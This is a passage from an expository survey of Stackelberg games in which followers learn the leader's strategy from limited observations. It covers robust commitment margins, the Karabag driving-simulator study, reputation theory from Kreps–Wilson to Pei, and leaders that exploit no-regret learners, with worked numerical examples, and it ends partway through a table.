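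$$\frac{\lambda n\sqrt m\,\nu(x)}{4\sqrt{k-1}},$$

where n is the number of follower actions and λ measures how sharply the follower favours better options.

They also construct a game, with a Stackelberg value of 1/2, in which followers misread every near-ideal strategy for a long time. Any strategy that would earn the leader at least 1/2 − ε against a fully informed follower loses at least ε to misreading until the number of encounters reaches roughly $1/(32\varepsilon^2)$. For ε = 0.01, their exact formula gives about 254 encounters. The leader can avoid this loss by moving further inward, but then it gives up more than ε immediately.

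Some games have an easier solution. Karabag and colleagues split the payoffs into a shared part, (A + B)/2, and a competitive part, (A − B)/2. If the competitive part varies little between outcomes, the leader can always play the action that leads to the follower's favourite outcome. The follower can easily infer this pure strategy, and the leader loses at most twice the range of the competitive part. If the shared part varies little, the leader can treat the game as zero-sum, with the same kind of guarantee. The problem is hardest between these cases, when the players' interests overlap enough that the leader wants to be understood but differ enough that it still wants to randomise.

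### Trying out more predictable strategies

Karabag and colleagues simulated 100 encounters between the car and a pedestrian whose choices change smoothly with his estimate. For a pedestrian who responds sharply (λ = 100), the car's best announced policy is to stop 53 percent of the time. After 100 encounters, that policy still had a lower average payoff than policies that stop more often. For a less sensitive pedestrian (λ = 5), the best announced rate is 77 percent, but stopping 80 or 90 percent of the time gave a higher payoff in the early encounters.

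They then generated 10,000 games with four actions for each player, in which the two players' payoffs were positively but weakly related. The leader chose its strategy by maximising

$$SR(x)-c\,\nu(x)^2,$$

where SR(x) is the strategy's payoff against a fully informed follower and c is a penalty on randomness. With c = 100, the leader ended up with pure strategies, which followers could read after one encounter. These had the higher average payoff for about the first 45 encounters. After that, the strategies with no penalty overtook them, although they were still losing something to misreading after 100. So the distance to the edge isn't the only thing a leader should reconsider when N is small. It may do better with a different action altogether.

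Another of their games shows that sampling error isn't always a problem. The leader and follower each draw a number from a normal distribution. The leader wins if the sum falls between 0.01 and 5, and the follower wins if it falls between −5 and −0.01. A follower who knows the leader's average can cancel it out, so the leader has to rely on the randomness of its draws to win. After k observations, the error in the follower's estimate adds $s^2/k$ to the variance of the sum, where $s^2$ is the leader's own variance. This error can replace some of the leader's randomness, so the leader can compensate exactly by reducing its variance by a factor of k/(k + 1), which gives it the same chance of winning as against a fully informed follower.

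### Twenty-four drivers at a junction

Karabag and colleagues also tested their theory in a driving simulator with 24 people aged 19 to 31. Participants drove up to a T-junction while an autonomous car approached on the through road. The payoffs were the same as in the pedestrian game, with the driver choosing whether to stop or go. Each participant met two types of autonomous car, 15 times each. Each type stopped in 10, 25, 40, 60, 75 or 90 percent of encounters, and participants had to work out the rate from experience. Before each encounter they estimated the chance that the car would stop and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

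Against fully informed drivers, stopping 60 percent of the time should have earned the car 0.8 per encounter, compared with 0.5 for stopping 75 percent of the time and 0.2 for 90 percent. In the experiment, the 60 percent car earned the least of the three. Its average was negative, so a car that always stopped, earning 0, would have done better.

The payoffs explain why the 60 percent car did so badly. A car that sometimes proceeds breaks even only if drivers go ahead in no more than one encounter in five. A driver who had seen nine encounters and best-responded to the observed frequency would go ahead about 27 percent of the time against the 60 percent car, but only 5 percent against the 75 percent car. Against this driver, the car's best stopping rate is about 76 percent, which gives it a payoff of 0.38.

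However, the participants didn't simply follow the frequencies. Most began with an estimate of 50 percent, although they had been told the rate could be anything, and moved away from it gradually. This looks more like the anchoring in Pita and colleagues' model. Such anchoring would particularly harm the 60 percent car, because it pulls the driver's estimate towards the point where going ahead becomes the better choice.

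On average, participants' estimates approached the true stopping rate for most types of car, and fastest for those that stopped 10 or 90 percent of the time. But in two sets of encounters, participants kept giving estimates well above 50 percent for a car that stopped 10 percent of the time. Final confidence was highest for the 90 percent car, at 4.28, and lowest for the 25 percent car, at 3.71. It was 4.14 for the 40 percent car, so confidence didn't rise consistently as the car became more predictable.

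Cars that stopped less than half the time earned more than the theory predicted for informed drivers. Some drivers misjudged these cars, and participants also seem to have been inclined to stop whatever they had seen. The 48 sets of encounters were divided among six types, so each type had only about eight sets if the split was even, and Karabag and colleagues report averages without statistical tests. The study supports choosing a wider margin at 15 encounters, but it can't separate the effects of sampling error from those of anchoring and ordinary caution.

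### Drawing less randomly

All these margins exist because independent draws produce uneven samples. A leader could instead keep the same frequencies but spread its actions more evenly. Suppose the guard divides its shifts into blocks of ten and protects target 1 in exactly four shifts of each block, in random order. An attacker who watches one complete block always sees a frequency of 0.4. He goes to target 1 and the guard earns 0.4, compared with the 0.28 it could earn from independent draws when the attacker has watched ten shifts.

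If the attacker notices the blocks, he can work out after nine shifts where the guard will be on the tenth and attack the other target. The guard's average payoff on that last shift then falls from 0.4 to −0.4. The attacker can also predict some of the earlier shifts fairly well, depending on where the guard has been so far in the block.

Muthukumar and Sahai leave open the choice between regular and random play. They add that in a finitely repeated game the leader may not even want to be easy to learn from. Theorem 2 doesn't settle that choice because it assumes independent draws.

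Regularity can be dangerous even when the two sides share interests. If a car strictly alternated between stopping and driving on, and the pedestrian could predict every move, he would wait whenever it was about to stop and cross whenever it was about to drive on, since crossing earns him 1 and waiting 0. The car would earn 0 and −8 in turn, an average of −4. The car is better off if the pedestrian knows how often it stops but can't predict when.

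## How much a leader can gain from being misread

A robust commitment is designed to prevent misreadings, but some misreadings help the leader, as when the smuggler overestimates the northern patrols and runs south. A leader might therefore choose a fixed strategy because followers are likely to misread it in a way that helps the leader. Muthukumar and Sahai use two small games to examine when this works, then prove a limit on how much the leader can gain in any game.

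### A game where misreading can only help

Their first game is zero-sum, so the table needs only the leader's payoffs. The follower's are the same numbers with the opposite sign.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Action 2** | 0 | 1 | 3 |

If the leader plays action 1 with probability p, its payoffs from the follower's three responses are p, 1 − p and 3 − 4p. A follower who knows p picks the response that gives the leader the lowest payoff, which is response 1 when p is below 1/2, response 2 when p is between 1/2 and 2/3, and response 3 when p is higher. The leader does best at p = 1/2, so the Stackelberg value V is 0.5.

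At p = 1/2, responses 1 and 2 both pay the leader 0.5, so it doesn't matter if the follower confuses them. Response 3 pays the leader 1. The follower chooses it only when action 1 makes up more than two thirds of the sample, which gives

$$f_N(1/2)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\Pr[\hat p_N>2/3].$$

With one observation, the follower sees action 1 half the time and then concludes that the leader always plays it, so the leader's average gain over V is 0.25. With ten observations, the leader gains only if the follower sees action 1 at least seven times, which happens in about 17 percent of samples, and the average gain falls to about 0.09. With 100 observations, it is about 0.0002. Muthukumar and Sahai give an upper bound on the gain that halves roughly every 12 observations.

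A leader who knows the sample size can do slightly better. Against a follower with one observation, the leader's payoff is $4p-5p^2$, which peaks at 0.8 when p = 0.4, compared with 0.75 at p = 1/2.

### A game where the gain turns into a loss

The second game, mentioned earlier as a case where short samples can help, adds a third response to the guard's game. At p = 1/2, the leader earns 0.5 if action 1 makes up at most half the sample, 0 if it makes up more than half but less than 5/7, and 1 if it makes up 5/7 or more. V is again 0.5. The table shows what the leader earns at p = 1/2 in each game.

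| Observations | Zero-sum game | Non-zero-sum game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

Muthukumar and Sahai's threshold of eight observations comes from an upper bound. Exact binomial sums show that the leader's payoff is below V with three observations, where it is 0.375, and with five or more. The leader does much better with four observations than with three because three out of four is enough to reach 5/7, while two out of three falls just short.

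When a small error leads to the neighbouring response, the leader loses nothing in the zero-sum game but loses 0.5 in the other game.

The leader gains from response 3 only when it is a mistake, so the leader has to play one strategy while appearing to play another. If the leader really played action 1 at least 5/7 of the time, response 3 would be correct and the leader would earn no more than V.

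In most games, as in the second one, the best announced strategy is either pure or vulnerable to small errors. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that this holds with probability one if we draw both players' payoffs from continuous distributions. The vulnerable strategies are mixed, and they leave the follower with a tie that would hurt the leader if the follower broke it the other way. Zero-sum games are an exception, but a random draw has no chance of producing one.

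### The limit for any fixed strategy

Let $f_N^*$ be the highest expected payoff that any fixed strategy can earn against a follower with N observations. Muthukumar and Sahai's Theorem 3 gives

$$f_N^*\ \le\ V+C\,n\sqrt{\frac mN},$$

where m is the dimension of the leader's problem, n is the number of follower actions, and C depends on the payoffs. Four times as many observations halve the largest gain the bound allows. The proof considers where the leader's strategy lies.

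On a boundary, a small error leads the follower to one of the responses tied there. These are all best responses to the leader's actual strategy, so none can give the leader more than V, the highest payoff from any strategy and any best response to it. Only a response from a more distant region could give more, and the chance of a sample landing that far away falls exponentially.

If the leader's strategy stays fixed inside a region, it is some distance from any strategy that would draw a different response, so all misreadings, profitable or not, become exponentially rare.

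The leader's remaining option is to move closer to a boundary as N grows, so that misreadings stay common. Suppose its strategy is a distance δ from the region of a neighbouring response. At the nearest point on that region's edge, the neighbouring response gives the leader at most V. Moving a distance δ from there can add at most Mδ, where M is the largest payoff in absolute value, so a misreading gives the leader at most V + Mδ. Muthukumar and Sahai use an inequality from Luc Devroye to show that once δ is at least $\sqrt{20m/N}$, the probability of an error that large is at most $3e^{-N\delta^2/25}$. Moving further from the boundary therefore increases how much more than V a misreading could be worth, but soon makes one very unlikely. The best compromise is a distance of order 1/√N, so the gain is of that order too.

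Blum and colleagues had already constructed a zero-sum game in which the leader achieves a gain of this order. In its smallest version, a guard protects one of two targets. It wins 1 if it catches an attacker at target 1 and loses 1 if it misses one there, while at target 2 it wins or loses only 0.01. Splitting its time evenly earns it 0, which is the Stackelberg value. Suppose instead that the guard protects target 1 with 55 percent probability on each shift, which is one standard error above an even split when the attacker has seen 99 shifts. About 16 percent of the time, the attacker sees target 2 protected more often and attacks target 1, and the guard earns 0.10 on average. Otherwise he attacks target 2, and the guard loses 0.001 on average. The guard's expected gain is therefore about 0.015. As the number of observed shifts, N, grows, a guard that stays one standard error above an even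 split keeps a gain proportional to 1/√N, so no general bound on the leader's gain can shrink faster than that.

Theorem 3 gives a useful rate, but its constants are too large for the bound to be a good estimate of the gain in a particular game. In the 2×3 zero-sum game with 100 observations, the main term in the proof is about 23, although no outcome gives the leader more than 3. The bound also doesn't imply that a gain exists. The coastguard boat can gain when the smuggler mistakenly runs south, but its best fixed schedule gets about 1.3 against a smuggler who has watched five nights, which is less than its Stackelberg value of 2.

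### Large games and small samples

For zero-sum security games, Blum and colleagues proved a limit that depends much less on the size of the game. They compare a defender who tailors its strategy to the attacker's sample size with a "lazy" one who uses the best announced strategy. If the defender has r patrols that can each cover at most d targets, and payoffs lie between −1 and 1, tailoring adds at most

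$$O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(rdN)}{N}}\right).$$

The bound on the defender's gain doesn't depend on the total number of targets. In N observations, an attacker can see at most rdN different targets protected, so at least one of the rdN + 1 most tempting targets looks completely unprotected to him. He prefers that target to any less tempting one, so the defender can gain only from his errors about these rdN + 1 targets. If he underestimates the protection of each by at most ε, the defender earns at most V + 2ε. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often larger errors occur.

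Tailoring can still be worthwhile when the attacker has seen very little. In another example from the same paper, one guard protects 100 targets, one per shift. It earns 1 if the attacker chooses the target it is protecting and loses 1/99 otherwise. Covering all the targets equally earns 0. If the attacker has seen only four shifts, the guard can choose at random among just five targets. At least one of the five will always look unprotected, although the guard is there a fifth of the time. If the attacker goes to that target, the guard earns about 0.19. If the attacker has seen 20 shifts, the guard would have to use 21 targets and would earn about 0.04.

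But the other 95 targets are unprotected and look no different from these five. Blum and colleagues assume that an attacker who sees several equally attractive targets picks the one that comes first on a fixed list, and the guard puts its five targets at the top. An attacker who chose at random would almost always pick one of the other 95, and the gain would disappear. The trick would work without the list if the five targets were slightly more valuable than the rest.

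The paper's most extreme construction gives the defender a gain of nearly 1/2. The defender protects each of a large group of targets half the time, but after any N observations at least one of them looks unprotected. To do this, the defender must be able to cover 126 targets at once against an attacker with five observations, and more than 92,000 against one with ten. The gain is consistent with Theorem 3, because m and n are so large in such games that the theorem's bound exceeds any possible payoff.

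### Who benefits when the strategy is easy to learn

Muthukumar and Sahai conclude that both players have an incentive to make the leader's strategy easier to learn from a limited sample, a result they find surprising in a non-cooperative game. Their theorems support this for the leader when misreadings hurt the leader, as in the original guard's game, where the leader's best payoff rises with the sample size. In a zero-sum game, the leader does at least as well against a follower who sees only a sample as against a fully informed one, and sometimes better, so it has no reason to help the follower learn. Karabag and colleagues cite research on making a control system's policy more random so that an observer can infer less about it.

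A follower can do better with less information about the leader's strategy. Against any given strategy, a follower can only lose by misreading it. But the leader chooses its strategy with the sample size in mind, and the margin it leaves for a poorly informed follower can benefit that follower. If the guard uses its best strategy for each sample size, the attacker earns about 0.62 with 10 observations, 0.58 with 100 and 0.54 with 1,000, compared with 0.50 when fully informed.

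The pedestrian also earns more when he has seen a few encounters than when he knows the car's policy exactly. If he has seen nine encounters and goes by the observed frequency, the car's best policy is to stop about 76 percent of the time, and he earns about 1.5 per encounter. If he knew the policy exactly, the car could stop just over half the time, and he would earn about 1. Both followers would do better if the leader believed they had seen very little.

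### What the limit assumes

Theorem 3 applies only if the leader draws every action independently from the same distribution. The boat that switched channels after 100 nights beat V without relying on sampling errors. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) makes a similar point about a follower that uses UCB1, a rule that favours actions with high past payoffs or few trials. The leader can first shape the follower's running averages and then change its own strategy.

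The follower also has to treat the observed frequencies as the leader's actual strategy. Suppose the smuggler instead classifies boats, like one of the pedestrians in Karabag and colleagues' model, and believes that every boat goes north either 10 or 40 percent of the time. The record of a boat that goes north on 25 percent of nights fits "40 percent" better, and more data makes the smuggler more likely to choose that label. He then stays in port, and the boat earns 2.25 a night, above its Stackelberg value of 2. This gain doesn't shrink as N grows, because the boat's true strategy isn't among the possibilities the smuggler considers.

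People don't seem to take samples at face value either. According to *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014), Pita and colleagues' anchoring-based strategy did best against human attackers with limited observations. We can't use Theorem 3 to predict how much a leader could gain from such attackers.

Knowing the follower's payoffs matters more for achieving V than for the upper limit, since ignorance can't raise the most a leader could earn. Suppose the boat faces a smuggler who has watched 300 nights, and it goes north 40 percent of the time, expecting to earn almost 1.8 a night. If the smuggler loses 3 instead of 4 when he is seized in the north, he prefers to run north whenever p is below 2/5. This puts the boat's supposedly safe schedule exactly on the boundary, and its average payoff is below zero. In *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity*, Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia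 warn that inaccurate payoff estimates can hurt the defender and show how a defender can learn an attacker's priorities from his responses.

When C is large, the leader's gain can also be large at realistic sample sizes. In the 2×3 zero-sum game, the region for response 2 runs from 1/2 to 2/3. Suppose we change the payoffs of response 3 so that this region ends at 0.51, while response 3 still gives the leader 1 at p = 1/2. After 2,500 observations, the leader would still gain about 0.08 from misreadings, compared with practically nothing in the original game. To make the region this narrow, we have to raise the largest payoff from 3 to 26.5, which also raises C.

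## Building a reputation with followers who judge the leader's type

A follower who only counts frequencies assumes that the leader is committed to one strategy. Economists model a more suspicious follower as having a prior over the leader's type. The leader may be either a commitment type, which plays the same strategy in every round no matter what, or an ordinary leader, which maximises its own payoff. The leader's reputation is the probability that followers currently give to the commitment type, and an ordinary leader can raise it by acting as that type would.

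### The chain-store problem

An established chain faces a different rival in each of a series of towns. The rival decides whether to enter, and the chain decides whether to fight a rival that does. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, uses these payoffs, with the chain's first:

| | Enter | Stay out |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | −1, −1 | a, 0 |
| **Accommodate** | 0, b | a, 0 |

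Here b is positive and a is greater than 1, so the chain would accept the loss from one fight to keep the next rival out.

Selten pointed out in 1978 that this plan fails. In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it accommodates. A fight in the second-last town would not deter the last rival, so the chain has no reason to fight there either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town. Rivals can foresee this, so they all enter and the chain never fights. Wolitzky explains why this seems unreasonable. If the chain has fought each of the first 100 rivals, the 101st must decide whether to trust a theory that has been wrong 100 times.

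In 1982, Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, resolved the paradox by adding a small probability that the chain is a tough type that always fights. If rivals expected an ordinary chain to accommodate from the start, a single fight would convince them that it was tough and keep out all later rivals, so accommodating from the start can't be an equilibrium. With n towns left, a rival stays out if the chain's reputation is above $\pi^n$. For these payoffs, π = b/(1 + b), the probability of a fight at which the last rival would break even.

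If b = 1 and the chain starts with a reputation of 1 percent, rivals stay out as long as at least seven towns remain, since $1/2^7$ is about 0.8 percent. Out of 1,000 rivals, the first 994 stay out. With a million rivals, still only the last six might enter.

The chain doesn't fight anyone in those 994 towns. The rivals stay out because they reason that even an ordinary chain would fight to protect its reputation, which is a lot to expect of them. The result also depends on which type we add. Adding a small chance that the chain is a type that always accommodates changes nothing. Fudenberg and Maskin showed in 1986 that, in games between long-lived players, a suitable choice of type can support a wide range of payoffs.

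### Counting the surprises

*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) avoids this problem by considering only what the leader could earn by copying a commitment type. It assumes that followers give positive probability to a type that always plays the leader's best pure commitment. The leader's payoff in any Nash equilibrium then exceeds a bound that approaches the payoff from that commitment as the leader becomes more patient. The discount factor δ measures patience, since a payoff in the next round is worth δ times the same payoff now.

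*Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) illustrates this with a firm that serves a new customer each round. The firm chooses its effort while the customer chooses between a customised and a standard product.

| | Customised | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Low effort** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Low effort always pays the firm more in the current round, so in a single round customers expect low effort and the firm earns 1. If the firm could commit to high effort, it would earn 2. A customer prefers the customised product only if she thinks high effort is more likely than not.

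Suppose customers give a probability of 1 percent to a type that always makes high effort. Let $\mu_t$ be that probability at the start of round t, and let $q_t$ be the total probability that the customer gives to high effort in that round, from either type. If the firm then makes high effort, Bayes' rule gives

$$\mu_{t+1}=\frac{\mu_t}{q_t}.$$

A customer who chooses the standard product has a $q_t$ of at most 1/2, so high effort in that round at least doubles the firm's reputation. After six such surprises it is at least 64 percent, and a seventh would take it above 100 percent. A firm that always makes high effort therefore meets at most six customers who choose the standard product. In general, if followers respond as the leader wants whenever they expect its action with probability at least q, they fail to do so in at most

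$$\frac{\log\mu_0}{\log q}$$

rounds. Because of the logarithm, the size of the prior matters surprisingly little. A prior of one in a million raises the limit only from 6 customers to 19.

The firm earns 0 from each of these six customers and 2 from everyone else. In the worst case the six come first, and the firm's average discounted payoff is $2\delta^6$. That is 1.88 when δ is 0.99, but only 1.06 when δ is 0.9, barely more than the firm would get without a reputation. The proof gives a figure for any discount factor, although Muthukumar and Sahai describe these results as asymptotic, which is true of the theorem as stated.

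Customers only have to come to expect high effort, even if they never conclude that the firm is the commitment type. The theorem implies that the firm earns at least as much as if it always exerted high effort, but it may not always do so in equilibrium. Pei (2023) notes in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* that there are equilibria in which the leader rarely takes the commitment action and followers do badly.

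### Mixed strategies and noisy records

The counting argument doesn't work if the commitment type randomises. Suppose the coastguard wants to pass for a type that goes north on half of all nights. A single patrol can then lower its reputation as well as raise it. Levine and Fudenberg extended their result to this case in 1992, using the theory of martingales, which describes how beliefs change as evidence arrives. Gossner's *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation* (2011) gives a shorter argument based on relative entropy, which Mailath and Samuelson set out in full.

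If the leader's actions follow the distribution x and the follower predicts y, the relative entropy is

$$D(x\,\Vert\,y)=\sum_i x_i\ln\frac{x_i}{y_i}.$$

It is zero if the prediction is exactly right and positive otherwise. A follower who gives the commitment type a prior probability μ must give any record at least μ times the probability it would have under that type. The relative entropy for the whole record is therefore at most −ln μ. It is also the sum of the expected errors in the individual rounds, so for a leader that copies the commitment type,

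$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[D(x\,\Vert\,y_t)\big]\ \le\ -\ln\mu.$$

With a prior of 1 percent, the total error can't exceed 4.6, however long the game lasts. If the firm always makes high effort, a customer who gives high effort a probability of 1/2 has an error of about 0.69. Dividing 4.6 by 0.69 gives about 6.6, so there can be at most six such customers, the same limit as before.

The smuggler runs north only if he expects a northern patrol with probability below 1/3. If the boat goes north half the time, his error whenever he runs north is at least 0.059, so he can do so on at most 78 nights on average. If the boat goes north 40 percent of the time, the minimum error falls to 0.0097 and the limit rises to 474 nights. At the ideal schedule of 1/3, an arbitrarily small error is enough for him to run north, so there is no limit.

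So the boat still needs a margin, as it did with a smuggler who counted patrols. Going north 40 percent of the time earns more per night once the smuggler expects it, but convincing him may take much longer. If we compare only the guaranteed totals, going north half the time is better unless the boat patrols for more than about 6,000 nights.

These limits are pessimistic because they have to hold in every equilibrium. A smuggler who only counted patrols would run north by mistake on about 4 nights in total if the boat went north half the time, and on about 25 if it went north 40 percent of the time. The suspicious smuggler may take longer to stop making this mistake because he has to allow for the possibility that the boat is an ordinary one, which could change its schedule at any moment.

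The same calculation works when followers see the leader's actions imperfectly. In another of Mailath and Samuelson's examples, customers see only a good or bad signal, which matches the firm's effort two times in three. A customer who thinks high and low effort are equally likely expects a good signal half the time, but a hard-working firm produces one two-thirds of the time. Her error is 0.057, and the limit on standard purchases rises from 6 to 81.

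Noise slows this firm in building a reputation but doesn't prevent it. Bagwell's follower could keep dismissing noisy signals because he was certain what the leader would do, but a follower with a 1 percent doubt can't do that forever. In Mailath and Samuelson's noisy example, if customers' choices are public and there is no commitment type, the only equilibrium outcome is low effort in every round. Reputation therefore makes more difference to the firm here than when customers see its effort perfectly.

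### The upper bound

The 1992 paper also proves an upper bound on a patient leader's payoff, and Gossner gives an explicit version. The bound follows from applying the entropy argument to the ordinary type. If followers start out 99 percent sure that the leader is ordinary, their total error in predicting an ordinary leader is at most −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. So in nearly every round they best-respond to something very close to what the leader is doing. When followers best-respond to the leader's strategy, the leader's payoff is at most the Stackelberg value V, so its average payoff can't remain above V as δ approaches 1.

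If the prior includes types close to every mixed strategy, and the record is informative enough for followers to tell those strategies apart, the lower bound also approaches V in almost all games. The firm's V is 2.5, which it approaches by choosing high effort just over half the time.

Unlike Muthukumar and Sahai's limit for frequency-counting followers, this upper bound also covers a leader that changes its play, because in equilibrium followers know what an ordinary leader plans to do, including when it plans to change. The upper bound therefore rests on a strong assumption, that followers give weight to the leader's actual plan, while the lower bound only requires them to give some weight to the commitment type. The smuggler who sorted every boat into one of two types gave no weight to the boat's actual schedule, so the boat could earn more than V indefinitely.

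### When followers never find out

Followers can sometimes prevent the leader from building a record. In Mailath and Samuelson's purchase game, the customer decides whether to buy before the firm chooses its effort. If she doesn't buy, both get 0. If she buys, high effort gives each of them 1, while low effort gives the firm 2 and the customer −1. In one equilibrium nobody ever buys, so nobody sees how hard the firm would have worked, and its reputation never changes. The chain store doesn't have this problem, because it wants its rivals to stay out.

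The leader also has to be around long enough to benefit from its reputation. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) stresses that Levine and Fudenberg's result relies on a leader who expects to play very many rounds. If each customer who doubted the firm had a 30 percent chance of being its last, the firm would still be operating after six such customers only about 12 percent of the time.

A follower who stays in the game may also suspect that the leader will behave well only until he starts to cooperate, and will then turn on him. No record of good behavior, however long, can prove him wrong, because he has never cooperated. Wolitzky explains that Levine and Fudenberg's theorem fails for such a follower, even if the leader is far more patient than he is. Noise can help, because if every signal is possible after every action, the follower sometimes sees how the leader behaves in situations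 that would otherwise never arise, and so learns its whole strategy.

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson showed in 2004 that when followers see noisy signals, an ordinary leader eventually loses its reputation for a commitment it would like to break. Once followers are nearly sure that the leader is committed, one bad signal hardly changes their minds, so the leader occasionally breaks the commitment. Over time, these lapses reveal its type. This is consistent with the lower bound, which applies to the discounted payoff from the start of the game and so gives little weight to the distant future. According to Wolitzky, a reputation can last or recover if the leader's type occasionally changes or if followers see only recent actions.

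### What the record leaves out

Harry Pei has studied several kinds of incomplete record, mostly in games where a seller chooses its quality and each buyer decides whether to trust the seller. The results depend on which information is missing from the record.

| What each follower sees | What a patient leader can secure |
|---|---|
| Every past action | Nearly its pure commitment payoff |
| How often the leader took each action in the last K rounds | Nearly its pure commitment payoff, for any K of at least 1, if good behaviour costs less when followers trust it |
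| The leader's last K actions and all earlier followers' choices | In some equilibria, only its worst equilibrium payoff from a single round |
| Only the actions the leader hasn't erased | Almost nothing above what it would earn with no trust |

In Pei's short-memory model, buyers don't know the order of the seller's last K actions or how long it has been trading. He assumes that high quality costs the seller less when buyers trust it. So if restoring a clean record is worthwhile when buyers distrust the seller, keeping one when they trust it is even more worthwhile. A seller that cheats with a clean record therefore never restores it, which means it can cheat from a clean record only once. A buyer who sees K clean rounds thinks it unlikely that the seller will cheat in this one.

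The prior matters much more here than with a full record. Suppose the prior is 1 percent and buyers trust the seller if they think high quality is more likely than not. Pei's theorem then requires the game to last about 200 rounds on average, or about two million if the prior is one in a million.

A longer memory can hurt buyers. Suppose they see the seller's last ten actions and expect an ordinary seller to cheat once every ten rounds. A buyer who sees that the seller cheated once knows that it isn't the commitment type, but she still trusts the seller because she expects only about a 10 percent chance of being cheated. The seller can therefore keep cheating at that rate. Pei shows that buyers are guaranteed nearly their best possible payoff only if K, the number of past actions they see, is below a cutoff.

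In Pei (2020), *Reputation Building under Observational Learning*, buyers see the choices of all earlier buyers but only the seller's last K actions. A seller earns 2 per round if it supplies high quality and the buyer trusts it. Without trust, it loses 1 by supplying high quality and earns 0 by supplying low quality. In the bad equilibrium for K = 1, a buyer never trusts a seller that has just supplied low quality, and trusts one that has just supplied high quality with only a small probability. Once one buyer trusts the seller, all later buyers do too.

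The seller is willing to supply high quality as long as that small chance covers its costs. With δ = 0.99, it breaks even if the chance is about 1 in 200. With δ = 0.999, 1 in 2,000 is enough. A more patient seller will wait longer for trust, so buyers can learn more slowly without discouraging it, and the delay cancels everything it would gain. Such equilibria exist for any finite K if the commitment type is rare enough.

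Pei finds that a small amount of information about the current product can solve this. If an inspector certifies a few high-quality products, and nobody can put the certificate on a bad one, a patient seller can secure its commitment payoff. Warnings about low-quality products don't have the same effect, because a product without a warning may have escaped inspection.

The most damaging gap in a leader's record is one the leader creates. In Pei (2023), *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, honest sellers always supply high quality and never erase reviews, while opportunistic sellers can erase a bad review for less than it would cost them to supply high quality. The remaining reviews are accurate, but buyers can't see how many are missing or how long the seller has been in business.

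Since anyone can have a spotless record, buyers have to judge sellers by how long the record is. If sellers stay in business for a long time, most honest ones have long records, so a short record looks suspicious and a new seller's reputation grows slowly. But an opportunistic seller can keep its current standing cheaply by erasing its lapses. It will pay for high quality only if each extra good review brings a large enough increase in trust. For sellers with long enough lifespans these requirements conflict, and an opportunistic seller's average payoff in every equilibrium is at most

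$$\frac{(1-\delta)c}{\delta},$$

where c is the cost of erasing a review. With δ = 0.99 and c = 0.5, that is about 0.005, compared with a commitment payoff of 1. The result holds even if 99 percent of sellers are honest, provided they stay in business long enough.

One possible remedy is for honest sellers to publish only part of their records, so that a short record no longer looks suspicious. Pei shows that this helps only if honest sellers are common enough for buyers to place some trust in a seller with no record.

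## Changing play once the follower has been taught

Followers who anticipate the leader's plans limit the leader's long-run payoff to about V. A follower that uses multiplicative weights doesn't consider those plans, so a leader can teach it one response and then change its play, as the boat did over 300 nights.

### What the leader can secure without switching

The leader can get close to V even if it never switches. In their Theorem 4, Deng and colleagues prove that for any ε > 0, a leader can earn at least

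$$(V-\varepsilon)T-o(T)$$

against any no-regret follower, where o(T) is a loss that grows more slowly than T. The leader has to know both players' payoffs, but not which no-regret rule the follower uses.

The difficulty is the tie at the ideal strategy x\*. A follower that is indifferent between two responses can choose either one forever without regret, so the leader has to make the intended response j strictly better. Deng and colleagues assume that no follower action is weakly dominated, meaning that no mixture of the other actions does at least as well whatever the leader plays. By Farkas's lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, there is then some leader strategy x′ against which j beats every other action by at least some κ > 0. The leader plays the mixture

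$$x=(1-\delta)\,x^*+\delta\,x'.$$

Against x, response j is better than any other by at least δκ. Each round in which the follower plays another response adds at least δκ to its regret, so if its total regret is at most R, it plays other responses in at most R/(δκ) rounds on average.

For the coastguard boat, x′ can be an even split between the channels. Against that split, staying in port earns the smuggler at least 1 more than either of his other actions. With δ = 0.4, the boat goes north on 40 percent of nights and earns 1.8 each night the smuggler stays in port. If he uses multiplicative weights, then under Hartline's regret bound he could run on up to about 31 percent of 10,000 nights, so the boat is guaranteed only about 0.4 a night. Over a million nights, he could run on up to about 3 percent, and the guarantee rises to 1.66.

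This is another robust commitment, but it needs a wider margin than one aimed at a follower who counts frequencies, because the leader knows much less about how this follower will behave. With a regret bound that grows like √T, the best margin shrinks only like $T^{-1/4}$.

Deng and colleagues also show that in zero-sum games, or when the follower has only two actions, no leader can earn more than V per round in the long run against a no-regret follower. Switching can therefore beat V only if the follower has at least three actions.

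### Top, then Bottom

Their Theorem 8 proves that such games exist, using the one below. The original has a very small payoff in place of 0.1.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader wants to play Bottom while the follower plays Right, which gives the leader a payoff of 2. But a follower who expects Bottom plays Mid, and the leader loses 2. If the leader commits to playing Top with probability p, the follower chooses Mid when p is below 1/2, Right when p is between 1/2 and about 0.91, and Left when p is higher. Right gives the leader 2 − 4p, which is at most 0 when p is at least 1/2, and Left gives the leader 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

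Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds, and the leader plays Top for the first 500 rounds and Bottom for the last 500. The follower plays whichever action has the highest running total.

| Rounds completed | Left | Mid | Right | Follower's next action | Leader's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 25 | −250 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 525 | 25 | −475 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Left or Right | 0 |
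| 750 | −200 | −250 | 0 | Right | 400 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | – | 900 |

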